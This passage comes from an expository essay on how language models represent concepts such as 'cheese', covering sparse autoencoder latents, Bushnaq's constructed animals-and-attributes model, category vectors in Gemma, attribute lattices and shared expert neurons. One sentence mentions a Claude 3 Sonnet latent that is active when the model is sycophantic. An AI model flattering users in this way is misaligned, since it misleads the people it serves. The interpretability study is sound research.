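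An SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding up its active latents, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this doesn't show the latents are meaningful parts of the vector. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of A4 paper and cut each sheet into ten columns of equal width. Many of the columns will be identical, and we can recombine them to rebuild many different words. What words with a common column share concerns the font and page layout, not their meanings.

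This reply seems right against an argument that relies only on reconstruction. It is weaker against a latent that changes the model's output when researchers steer with it, because a column shared by two sheets of paper has no further effect. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests the feature has a causal role. So whether a latent is part of a meaning depends on what the rest of the model does with it, which can't be determined from the reconstruction.

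Grindrod then looks at which latents SAEs actually find. The first example is the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator talks of growing grim about the mouth. It uses the SAE with 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer transformer. Only four latents make a noticeable contribution:

| What the latent responds to | Activation, as a share of the latent's maximum |
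|---|---|
| forms of the word "grow" | 45% |
| words before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| verbs that end in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs to do with the human body | 8% |

The labels are rough. The texts that most activate the last latent include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. That fits a sentence about someone's mouth, so all four latents capture something true about the word in its sentence. But one latent carries nearly all of the core meaning, and the others add grammar and context. They do not break the idea of growth into simpler ideas such as change, size and time.

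If anything, this resembles a distinguisher for "grow" with a few markers around it. However, it is a single example from a one-layer model, and Grindrod picked it because it was unusually clean. A model that small has little opportunity to replace a word's identity with a more abstract description, so one would expect it to have a latent for the word itself.

The second piece of evidence is a random sample of 25 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. It includes latents for roofs, sports injuries, air conditioning systems, aviation regulations and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. One latent, for salt, might be part of what the model represents about cheese, but most of the others are far too specific to serve as a vocabulary of basic meanings. A further sample, from a Matryoshka SAE, a design that encourages some latents to be more general than others, looked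 little better. Its more general latents included ones for forms of the verb "to be" and for punctuation that marks quoted speech.

A sample of 25 latents is too small to show that basic attributes are absent. The SAEs in the first sample had about 16,000 latents each. If 1% of those represented basic attributes, each layer would have about 160, enough for a fairly rich description of food. A random sample of 25 would still contain none of them 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78).

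Grindrod's more general argument doesn't rely on the sample. Given a large enough dictionary, the sparsity penalty favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for blue and square, much as it favoured a single cheese latent over dairy and solid. The largest dictionaries have tens of millions of latents, far more than there are words in English, so training puts little pressure on an SAE to find basic parts. The result is a flat list of latents with no stated relations between them, which Grindrod compares to Fodor's later theory of concepts without parts. This is good reason not to expect an SAE to recover the parts of meaning, but it is much weaker evidence about the language model, which may combine blue and square even if the SAE's dictionary doesn't.

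Grindrod prefers a third option, *holism*, on which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. In an embedding space, "cheese" means what it does because it is close to "butter" and "milk" and far from "tax". Two models with different dimensions can capture the same meaning if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. SAE features would then be further points in the same network of similarities, rather than components that words are built from. This view is complicated by the fact that directions are continuous, while meanings seem to be discrete. There is always another direction between any two features, but we wouldn't expect the one exactly halfway between salt and air conditioning to be a meaningful feature.

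Holism describes where the vectors lie, which doesn't settle whether a concept has a dedicated representation or is a bundle of features. Cheese may be close to butter because both contain the same dairy feature, or because training put two dedicated directions near each other, and cheese would have the same neighbours in both cases.

### Two networks for the same category

Two small networks in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) show what a unit for a category could do if it carried no information beyond the attributes. The networks sort imaginary objects. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. Each network has to predict an object's unobserved properties from its observed ones.

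In the first network, each of the five properties has a unit, and every unit connects to every other. In the second, each property's unit connects only to a central unit for the category "blegg". An object that is furred and egg-shaped activates the central unit, which then activates the units for glowing and vanadium. The first network has no unit for bleggs, but it reaches much the same predictions after activity has passed back and forth between the property units for a while.

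The second network's central unit reduces the number of connections needed. For five properties, the first network needs ten connections and the second needs five. For 100 properties, the first needs 4,950 and the second needs 100. The second network also produces its answer in one step, while the first may oscillate or count the same evidence twice. But the first network can more easily store exceptions, for example that red objects never glow even when they are otherwise bleggs. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is closer to the second network. Some later comments on the essay dispute this, and one argues that the cortex looks more like a sparsely connected version of the first.

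In a sequel, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky points out that someone who knows every property of an odd object may still feel the need to ask whether it is really a blegg. People felt the same way about whether Pluto was a planet, although they knew its mass and orbit. The feeling might come from a structure like the second network, which has a unit whose value can seem unsettled even after all the properties are known.

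The question is sometimes meaningful. One commenter on *Neural Categories* notes that properties tend to go together because some process produces them together, so the central unit may represent that process. Smen has the usual attributes of cheese but isn't made by curdling milk. If a model represents how a food was made, its cheese variable could contain information that the attributes dairy, solid, salty and aged leave out. Even if the attributes completely determine a unit's value, the rest of the network can still use that unit as a variable.

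### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The same possibility arises for directions in a language model. Lucius Bushnaq (2025), in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts with some of the responses to them, describes a hypothetical model in which both the animals and their attributes are features, although the animals have no component beyond their attributes. The target is a set of three assumptions that researchers often make together:

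1. Each feature is a single number, $c_i(x)$, for a given text $x$.
2. A reader can recover that number, at least approximately, by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction: $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$.
3. The activation vector is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis: $a(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, f_i$.

Bushnaq thinks many people take the third to follow from the first two, and the example is meant to show that it does not.

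The model has features for 1,000 animals, including elephants, giraffes and parrots, each with its own direction. All of these directions lie in a subspace with only 50 dimensions, and 50 attribute directions, such as furriness, size and tail length, span the same subspace. Each animal is therefore both one of 1,000 directions and a particular setting of the 50 attributes.

Some parts of the model use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may cause problems for people with allergies. Some of these parts have nothing to do with animals, because the model uses the same size direction for houses and economies. Bushnaq counts both the animals and the attributes as features, since parts of the model's computation depend on each.

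A two-dimensional version shows the problem with the third assumption. Suppose size lies along (1, 0), greyness lies along (0, 1), and the elephant direction is (0.8, 0.6). When the model processes text about an elephant, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). The elephant reader then outputs 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the size reader 0.8, and the greyness reader 0.6.

Either set of features is enough to rebuild the vector:

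$$1 \times (0.8,\, 0.6) = (0.8,\, 0.6)$$

$$0.8 \times (1,\, 0) + 0.6 \times (0,\, 1) = (0.8,\, 0.6)$$

But the sum over all three features is (1.6, 1.2), which counts everything twice. The same happens with all 1,050 features, because the 1,000 animal features alone add up to the whole vector, and so do the 50 attribute features.

A commenter, Joseph Miller, asked whether the animals and attributes together were not simply a larger dictionary, with even more directions than dimensions. As a list of directions, they are. One can also make the sum come out right by halving every coefficient:

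$$0.5 \times (0.8,\, 0.6) + 0.4 \times (1,\, 0) + 0.3 \times (0,\, 1) = (0.8,\, 0.6)$$

Now the coefficients are wrong, however. The dictionary gives the elephant a value of 0.5, while the elephant reader gets 1. If researchers draw a diagram of the model with these coefficients as its nodes, the reader's input comes from three places:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 1$$

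Half of it comes from the elephant node and half from the attributes. In the full model, the elephant reader would have links from the elephant and all 50 attributes, and the size reader would have links from size and all 1,000 animals, though only the animals in the current text would contribute. If the dictionary contains only animals, the elephant reader stays simple but the size reader needs 1,000 links. If it contains only attributes, the size reader is simple, but a rule that associates cats in space with rainbows needs 50 links just for the cat.

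The two kinds of feature can still share the space because the interference between them is modest. Give every direction length one and put the 50 attributes at right angles to one another. The elephant direction is then a weighted sum of the attributes, and the squares of its 50 weights must add up to 1. If the weights are of similar size, each square is about 1/50, so each weight is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.14$$

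in size, with a positive or negative sign. Each weight is also the dot product of elephant with that attribute. If the model adds a "tiny" feature at strength 1 to the elephant vector, the elephant reader therefore gets something like 0.86 or 1.14, where it would otherwise get 1. Two random directions in 50 dimensions also have a typical dot product of about 0.14, so elephant interferes with pink about as much as it does with parrot. There is a limit to how many features the model can add in this way. With seven of them, the errors could add up to almost 1 if they all had the same sign, and the reader could no longer tell whether an elephant was there.

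An SAE's sparsity penalty would presumably favour latents for the animals here, since one elephant latent adds 1 unit to the penalty, while 50 attribute latents of equal size add 50 × 0.14, or about 7. Researchers would then find a clean elephant latent even though nothing is left of the model's elephant representation once they subtract its attributes.

The commenter chanind suggested that the sparsity penalty could recover the true features even though there are more directions than dimensions. Bushnaq replied that only the animals are sparse, because every animal has a value on all 50 attributes. Mathematical guarantees that a sparse dictionary is unique do not apply to features like these attributes.

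### Whether the elephant is real

The main disagreement in the thread is over whether such a model has a concept of an elephant. According to chanind, it doesn't, because the attributes are the base units and an elephant is only a set of attributes that often occur together. On this view, a true elephant direction would be a label at nearly right angles to everything else, so that the model could combine it with any attributes. Adam Newgas agreed that a model that fully represents elephants as sums of attributes has "no fundamental notion of an elephant". The part of the model that picks up the fact that elephants are afraid of mice would respond to grey, big, mammal and so on, rather than to a separate elephant feature. Newgas called this description an annoying mouthful that would recur all over the model, but a faithful account of how it works.

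Bushnaq did not object to calling the attributes base units. But some directions in the space are still special because parts of the network read them, and those parts are very hard to recognise from a description that mentions only attributes. Similarly, every neural network is a collection of neurons, but few people think a list of neurons is the best way to understand one.

This answer seems right, but it matters how many readers use a direction. A single reader does not make a direction special, because the last layer of a language model computes each token's score as a dot product, so even a model with nothing but attributes has a reader for the token "cheese". It matters much more if readers for unrelated facts, such as facts about mould, wine and mousetraps, all use nearly the same weighted sum of attributes, because that would be hard to explain unless the model treats the sum as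 one thing.

#### An elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes

chanind also objected that the model could not represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk as different from a tiny, furry, pink rabbit with no trunk. The two have the same attributes, so they would be identical if an animal were the sum of its attributes.

Bushnaq replied that the model can add a few attributes to the vector for an animal:

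$$a = f_{\text{rabbit}} + f_x + f_y + f_z$$

The readers for facts about rabbits still respond to this vector. The reader for attribute $x$ gets 1 plus the value rabbits normally have, so a cute rabbit registers as slightly cuter than "cute" or "rabbit" alone. Bushnaq did not find that strange and said human associations seem to work similarly. The model cannot give a rabbit arbitrary attribute values, but it could not do so with random feature directions either, because in that case too it can have only a few features active at once.

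Both sides have a point, but they seem to mean different things by "the same attributes". If all 50 values are the same, the two vectors are identical and no reader can distinguish the animals. If the text only applies the same four adjectives to both animals, the other 46 values still differ. Two unit vectors at right angles are √2 apart, or typically 0.2 apart on each of 50 attributes, and the elephant and rabbit readers can add up these differences.

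J Bostock's version of the example had only seven attributes: grey, big, trunk, ears, African, mammal and wise. If the model swaps big for tiny, six of the seven still match, and the elephant reader gets 6/7, or 0.86, of its usual value. If cheese had only the attributes dairy, solid, salty and aged, a mild, runny vegan cheese would match at most one of them, and the cheese reader would get at most 1/4 of its usual value. A bundle can stand in for an identity component fairly well if it has dozens of attributes, but not if it has four.

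The model could also treat a tiny elephant as a new animal with its own direction. Bushnaq called it an "exampledon", an animal that happens to look like a tiny elephant. Bostock asked whether the difference lies mainly in what the model does afterwards. Suppose exampledons have bright purple spleens and none of the 50 attributes covers spleens. The model might then need a part of an MLP that produces "purple" when "exampledon" and "spleen" occur together. Such a fact has to attach to the animal as a whole. Similarly, the fact that photographers ask people to say "cheese" has to attach to cheese as a whole, because it has nothing to do with milk or salt.

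#### Facts that the model learns later

Newgas's own test was to train the finished model on new facts, for example that some animals' names score highly in the board game Scrabble. Suppose the model adds an attribute for this. The old reader for fear of mice would still respond to grey, big, mammal and the rest, because nothing in the new data concerned fear. Readers that form during the new training may respond to the old attributes plus the Scrabble score. The old and new readers would then respond to different sets of attributes, and an interpretability tool that labelled both "elephant" would be misleading. In a model with an identity component, both readers would use that component, whatever else they used, so one could say what they had in common.

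Bushnaq agreed that a tool should show two related directions in Newgas's example, but said an ordinary model could have the same problem. New training might shift its elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with other features, while an old reader of that direction kept using the previous one. On a second reading, Bushnaq took the objection to be that the shift is meaningful in one case and arbitrary in the other. He did not see why that should matter, as long as the tool can detect the size of the shift.

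How big it is depends, again, on the size of the bundle. If an elephant has 50 attributes with a weight of 0.14 each and gains one more, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.02}} \approx 0.99$$

and the old and new readers would hardly ever disagree. If cheese has four attributes with a weight of 0.5 each and gains a fifth, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. After a few more additions, old and new readers would be responding to noticeably different things. Newgas's objection therefore has real force for small bundles and rather little for large ones.

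#### Adding an identity component

Bushnaq also argued that the example still holds if elephants are more than their attributes. Suppose the 1,000 animals lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. Fifty dimensions hold the attributes, and in the other fifty each animal has its own random direction. Every animal now has an identity component, but Bushnaq expects much the same trouble with dictionaries.

Whether this causes a problem depends on which part of the vector the elephant readers use. If they use only the random label, a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes describes the model well, as chanind wanted. But a reader that also uses the attributes gets less interference from other animals. If each animal's vector is divided equally between the label and the attributes, and the attributes are as good as random, the typical interference from another animal is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, for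 a reader of the label alone and $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.10, for a reader of the whole vector. Using the attributes is a disadvantage only when an animal has unusual ones. As chanind pointed out earlier in the thread, if the training data contained no pink elephants, nothing in training would push the model to read "elephant" alone instead of "elephant plus grey". So a model might have an identity component for cheese while its readers still depend on dairy and salt.

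Logan Riggs concluded from the thread that it is best to use whichever description is shortest for the text at hand. An ordinary rabbit would be described as "rabbit" and a particularly cute one as "rabbit" plus a little "cute", which is simpler than a long list of attributes or a mixture of rabbit and other cute animals. This requires a method that can choose between the descriptions without forcing them all into one sum. Bushnaq suggests breaking the model's weights down into separate small computations, then looking at which directions each one reads and writes. In the hypothetical model, this would find both the animals and the attributes.

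Bushnaq expects real models to be like this quite often, since they seem to consist of many separate circuits with no obvious reason to share one set of features, but calls this a "dumb guess". Although the example is constructed rather than measured, it shows that anyone looking for the concept of cheese in a model has to check separately whether anything remains of it without its attributes and whether later parts of the model read it as a unit.

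## How model features line up with human categories

Both checks assume that cheese is a useful category for the model. People have a word for cheese because they make, buy and eat it, but a model learns whatever variables help it predict text. Its categories could overlap a great deal with human ones without matching them exactly.

### Features that are not concepts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts from features, although researchers often describe an interpretable latent as a concept that the model has. A concept stands for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and can be part of a thought, such as that the bridge is large. A feature can be any regularity that a latent tracks. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is sycophantic. People can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even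 knowing what it is, and the same may be true of the model. Other latents might correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty.

According to Chalmers, philosophical theories of what an internal state represents mostly appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries information about cheese if it reliably occurs when cheese is the subject. It meets the use condition if it also drives later processing and behaviour related to cheese. Labels based on the texts that most strongly activate a latent are evidence only about the information it carries, so a latent labelled "cheese" might play no part in what the model goes on to write about cheese.

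A model's categories can also be narrower than a concept. Chalmers mentions that one method for locating and editing facts in a model treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests the method finds something closer to a word than a concept. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same subject in several languages and in images. The two findings come from different models and methods, so both may be right.

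### The missing boroughs

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest SAE, they found latents for only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs. Yet when asked, the model could name tens of streets in many boroughs and list all 32, including those for which they had found no latent.

The simplest explanation is that the SAE was too small. Most boroughs rarely come up in text, so a latent for one does little to reduce the SAE's loss. A larger SAE might have had latents for the rest, but that would not fully settle the question, because larger SAEs also split latents that smaller ones already have.

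Alternatively, the model may represent some boroughs as combinations of attributes that each have their own latent. For Bexley, these could be "London", "local government", "suburb" and "south-east".

The model may also lack any variable, single or composite, for some boroughs. "Barnet" follows "Barking and Dagenham" in the alphabetical list, and a model that has seen the list often enough could recite it without representing Barnet as a place. The street names are harder to explain this way, though many separate associations between names might be enough.

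### Knowledge without a variable

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis defends this last possibility in general terms. Smith points out that a model's ability to recall a fact implies that it has a latent for that fact only if a model can't know something without devoting a direction to it. When nobody has found such a latent, people tend to conclude that it exists but hasn't been discovered yet.

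The alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from *tacit* ones. A cell in a spreadsheet represents a number explicitly. A system knows something tacitly if it reliably behaves correctly even though nothing inside it represents what it knows. Smith's example is chess. We would expect a good player to have some internal picture of the board, but the picture doesn't explain how the player chooses a move, since choosing one from the picture is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. If every step required looking up a further representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must respond correctly without one. Its knowledge of how knights move might consist of a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no internal statement of the rule.

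Besides a dedicated representation or an attribute bundle, a third possibility is that the model handles cheese through separate parts, with no variable for cheese and no shared set of variables for its attributes. One part might continue sentences about fondue with "cheese", another might do the same for mousetraps, and a third might make "mature" likely before "cheddar". Together, these parts would amount to knowing a good deal about cheese. If the model used an attribute bundle instead, changing the dairy variable should affect everything that depends on dairy.

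The argument from chess shows that some knowledge has to be tacit, but it doesn't show that knowledge of cheese is tacit. It works best for rules about how to use a representation, and Smith grants that we would be surprised to find no representation of the board. A model that reads "cheese" early in a paragraph and answers a question about it later also has to carry information from one place to the other. Tacit knowledge is hard to confirm, because failing to find a variable may only mean that the search was poor.

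### Whether "dog" is simpler than "greyhound"

Smith also questions what a search for variables should look for, and in particular the usual assumption in work on SAEs that each direction stands for one simple concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be simple too, or it could be "dog" with some additions. Smith doubts that the world has a natural breakdown into simple concepts that would settle such cases.

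Smith compares a catalogue of ever more precise features to the memory of Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Funes gives every number its own name and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary of features could likewise contain separate latents for cheddar, mature cheddar and mature cheddar from Somerset without helping anyone understand how the model uses them.

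No concept seems to be simple in itself, but a particular model can still have either one direction that it reads for all dogs or only separate directions for breeds, because that depends on its weights. Smith's more troubling point is that the answer may depend on which computation one looks at. In small models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But for many of these latents, the texts that activated them most across a whole dataset suggested a more specific role. So a label based on a latent's top texts can differ from the latent's role in a given sentence. Some variables might not correspond to anything in the text, such as a count of how many times the model has repeated an internal step.

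### A vector for each category

"Dog" and "greyhound" belong to a hierarchy, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a model might represent one. They consider only the last step, in which the model scores each possible next token $y$ by taking the dot product of the final activation vector $\ell$ with a fixed vector for that token, $g(y)$:

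$$P(y) \propto \exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$$

The first step, whitening, transforms the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. A matching change to $\ell$ keeps the probabilities unchanged.

On their definition, a vector represents the category "animal" if adding it to $\ell$ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not change the odds between one animal and another. Adding $v$ changes the logarithm of the odds between "dog" and "cat" by

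$$v \cdot (g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat}))$$

In the ideal case, all animal words have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words have a dot product of zero. Equal dot products can't reflect Rosch's finding that some members of a category are more typical than others, although Park and colleagues expect the values in real models to vary around the ideal.

They then choose the length of each category's vector so that its square equals this shared dot product. If category $z$ falls under category $w$, it follows that

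$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

The vector for "dog" minus the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". If all dairy foods were either cheese or yoghurt, for example, the vectors could be (1, 0) for dairy, (1, 1) for cheese and (1, −1) for yoghurt, with the word "cheddar" at (1, 1) and "skyr" at (1, −1).

- Adding dairy raises the scores of "cheddar" and "skyr" by 1 each, so the odds between them stay the same.
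- Adding cheese minus dairy, which is (0, 1), raises "cheddar" by 1 and lowers "skyr" by 1.
- Adding cheese does both, which raises "cheddar" by 2 and leaves "skyr" alone.

This gives a geometric answer to Fodor's residuum problem. Subtracting dairy from cheese leaves whatever separates cheese from other dairy foods. However, that remainder, (0, 1), could itself be the sum of a direction for solid and a direction for aged. A category vector is therefore consistent with either a dedicated representation or a bundle of attributes.

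Park and colleagues treat the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Three alternatives give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Each side of the triangle is the difference between the vectors for two alternatives, and all three sides are perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

#### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2B, an open Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each one, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 is the ideal value for members, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for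 most noun categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0.

They also calculated what happens to the odds between pairs of words when one adds a contrast between two broad categories:

| Contrast added | Change in log-odds for its own words | Narrower contrast | Change in log-odds for its words |
|---|---|---|---|
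| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the theory's predictions, but the spread matters too, because the theory requires no change for any pair. A deviation of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by more than three. The numbers also depend only on the token vectors, since the activation vector cancels out of the calculation. We can use them to infer how one could steer the model's final step, but not what the model computes when it reads about animals.

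#### How much of the geometry is automatic

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique of the workshop version of this research, ran the same code on categories of random, unrelated objects. These categories also produced perpendicular vectors and polytopes, as did animal categories in a model with random, untrained token vectors.

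The critique blames the whitening step, which pushes the token vectors towards right angles with one another. Suppose the vectors $c$, $b$ and $t$ for "cheese", "bicycle" and "tax" have length one and are exactly perpendicular. With the lengths that Park and colleagues require, the vector for a made-up category of these three words is their average, $m = (c + b + t)/3$, and

$$m \cdot (c - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

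The vector for "cheese" minus the vector for the nonsense category is perpendicular to the vector for the nonsense category. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other, but 2,048 dimensions are enough for most pairs to be nearly perpendicular.

The definition gives every word outside a category a value of zero. Words for joy are outside the category of sadness, just as "cheese" is, so they come out perpendicular to it. This makes another objection in the critique, that one would expect words for joy to point the opposite way from sadness, less of a problem than it seems.

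Park and colleagues ran several controls in the version they published in 2025. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the vectors were no longer perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because subtracting any unrelated vector $r$ from a category's vector leaves a part that points against $r$. If the two vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, the cosine between their difference and $r$ is −0.71 whatever the categories mean. In a better control, they estimated the parent and child vectors from separately chosen samples of 70% of each category's words. The real vectors remained close to perpendicular, while shuffled ones gave cosines of around −0.2. The most convincing result is that the vectors for sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" are similar in the real model and almost perpendicular after shuffling, so words in related categories do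 share a component.

That shared component may have a humble origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that the tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance. They proved that this is enough to produce a hierarchy of directions. Take four words, "cheddar", "brie", "apple" and "pear". Let the similarity of each word to itself be 1, to the other word of its kind 0.5, and to words of the other kind 0.1:

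$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the main axes along which the words' vectors vary, and each eigenvalue measures how much variation its axis accounts for. Apart from an axis on which all four words have the same value, the axis with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates cheeses from fruits. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, while the axes that separate cheddar from brie and apple from pear have eigenvalues of only 0.5. The calculation produced a direction for cheese using only counts of which words occur together.

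Nava and Wyart confirmed the pattern in word2vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word a single vector, and then in Gemma 2B's token vectors. Word2vec has no later layers that could use a category, so a clear direction for cheese among a model's token vectors is poor evidence that the model has a variable for cheese. A model could still learn to use directions that come from word statistics.

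*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues works only on the last layer's token vectors, and only for things with single-token names, which excludes the baseball player Babe Ruth, for example. To study earlier layers, the paper looks for a linear map from something's representation in one layer to the representation of its category in a later one.

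### Categories as combinations of attributes

Park and colleagues define a category by its members. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this leaves out what the members have in common, and defines categories by their attributes instead. Each attribute $m$ has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. A concept with the set of attributes $Y$ is the region of vectors $v$ that pass every threshold:

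$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m \quad \text{for all } m \in Y$$

If birds are defined as things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, adding "hunts" to the definition gives the smaller region of birds of prey. Each added attribute narrows the region, so the regions form a hierarchy without any vector for "bird".

This region is the strictest form of the attribute bundle. It behaves like a definition, because a food must meet the threshold for every attribute. A single direction made out of attributes behaves more like a prototype, because a large amount of one attribute can make up for the lack of another. If dairy and solid are the two coordinates, each with a threshold of 1, then cream at (3, 0) is not cheese, however much dairy it has, while a food at (1, 1) is. Along the cheese direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, cream scores 1.8 and the other food scores 1.4, so any threshold low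 enough to include the other food also includes cream.

To test the idea, Xiong took five domains from WordNet, including food, and had the model GPT-4o write a list of yes-or-no attributes for each domain and decide which objects had them. Each object's vector was an average of last-layer activations over its name and synonyms. For each attribute, Xiong used a training set to find the direction that best separated objects with the attribute from those without it, and put the threshold halfway between the two groups. These were then used to predict attributes, and also to predict which terms fall under which others. A term counts as falling under another if it scores highly on the attributes that are prominent in the broader term. The results for food are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found:

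| Model | Task | Fitted directions | Simple averages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | attributes | 80.1 | 68.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 7B | attributes | 80.0 | 51.2 | 46.3 |
| Mistral 7B | attributes | 78.2 | 62.1 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | which terms fall under which | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 7B | which terms fall under which | 75.6 | 50.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral 7B | which terms fall under which | 62.0 | 54.8 | 33.3 |

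Attributes of animals and plants were slightly easier to predict than those of foods, and attributes of events and cognition were harder. The fitted directions beat simple averages except when predicting which plant terms fall under which others in Mistral, where the directions scored 57.1 and the averages scored 60.5.

Xiong also used the attributes to combine concepts. The method is meant to find the narrowest category that covers two concepts, and for a dog and a wolf it sensibly returned "predator", "animal" and "canine". It is also meant to find what falls under both concepts. Nothing is both a carrot and a parsnip, but for that pair the method returned "carrot", "parsnip", "radish" and "beet", which looks more like a list of similar concepts than an intersection.

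These experiments show that one can read many attributes from a model's activations by applying a threshold along a direction, though the usual limits of probes apply. Attributes whose probes also work on new foods are better evidence of a shared direction, because a probe that only added up separate variables for individual foods would fail on foods outside its training set. But foods with similar attributes also appear in similar texts, which could put their vectors close together anyway. Because GPT-4o chose the attributes, the method would not reveal a category that the model uses but people have no word for.

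### Neurons shared between similar concepts

Another way to compare the two sets of categories is to check whether models and people treat the same things as similar. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) did this with three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each word, such as "cat", they collected 400 generated sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, then tested every neuron as a detector for the word. They counted neurons with an average precision above 0.5 as "experts". This standard is not very demanding, since random guessing would score about 0.29 (400/1,400).

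One measure of the similarity of two words is the number of expert neurons they share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Across 1,000 pairs of words, the rank correlation between this measure and human judgements of similarity was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest, compared with 0.84 between people. Similarity between the models' final-layer vectors for the words on their own had a correlation of at most 0.25 with human judgements, but this comparison is rather unfair, because the expert neurons were identified using hundreds of sentences per word.

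The study also looked for hierarchies. If $E(c)$ is the set of experts for concept $c$, one can take the experts that four animals have in common and ask what share are also experts for the word "animal":

$$\frac{|E(\text{animal}) \cap E(\text{dog}) \cap E(\text{cat}) \cap E(\text{horse}) \cap E(\text{cheetah})|}{|E(\text{dog}) \cap E(\text{cat}) \cap E(\text{horse}) \cap E(\text{cheetah})|}$$

In the largest model, the share was 42%. Across ten domains, it ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports, with vegetables at 69%. When the researchers paired the broad words with the wrong members, the share never exceeded 15%.

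Overlap this far above chance is hard to attribute to superposition alone, since accidental sharing of neurons should not follow the hierarchy so closely. We would expect this overlap if dogs and cats share features, but also if many neurons respond to the kind of text in which animals appear. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not activate or remove the shared neurons, so they cannot say what the neurons contribute to the output.

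More than half of the expert neurons shared by dog, cat, horse and cheetah did not fit the hierarchy, because they were not experts for "animal". They might track a category that all four belong to, such as mammals, four-legged animals or furry animals, or one that has no name in English.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some representations fit neither of the two main pictures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that take more than one number to describe. A feature with two coordinates might be two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or a set of alternatives that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate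 limits what the other can be and both are usually active.

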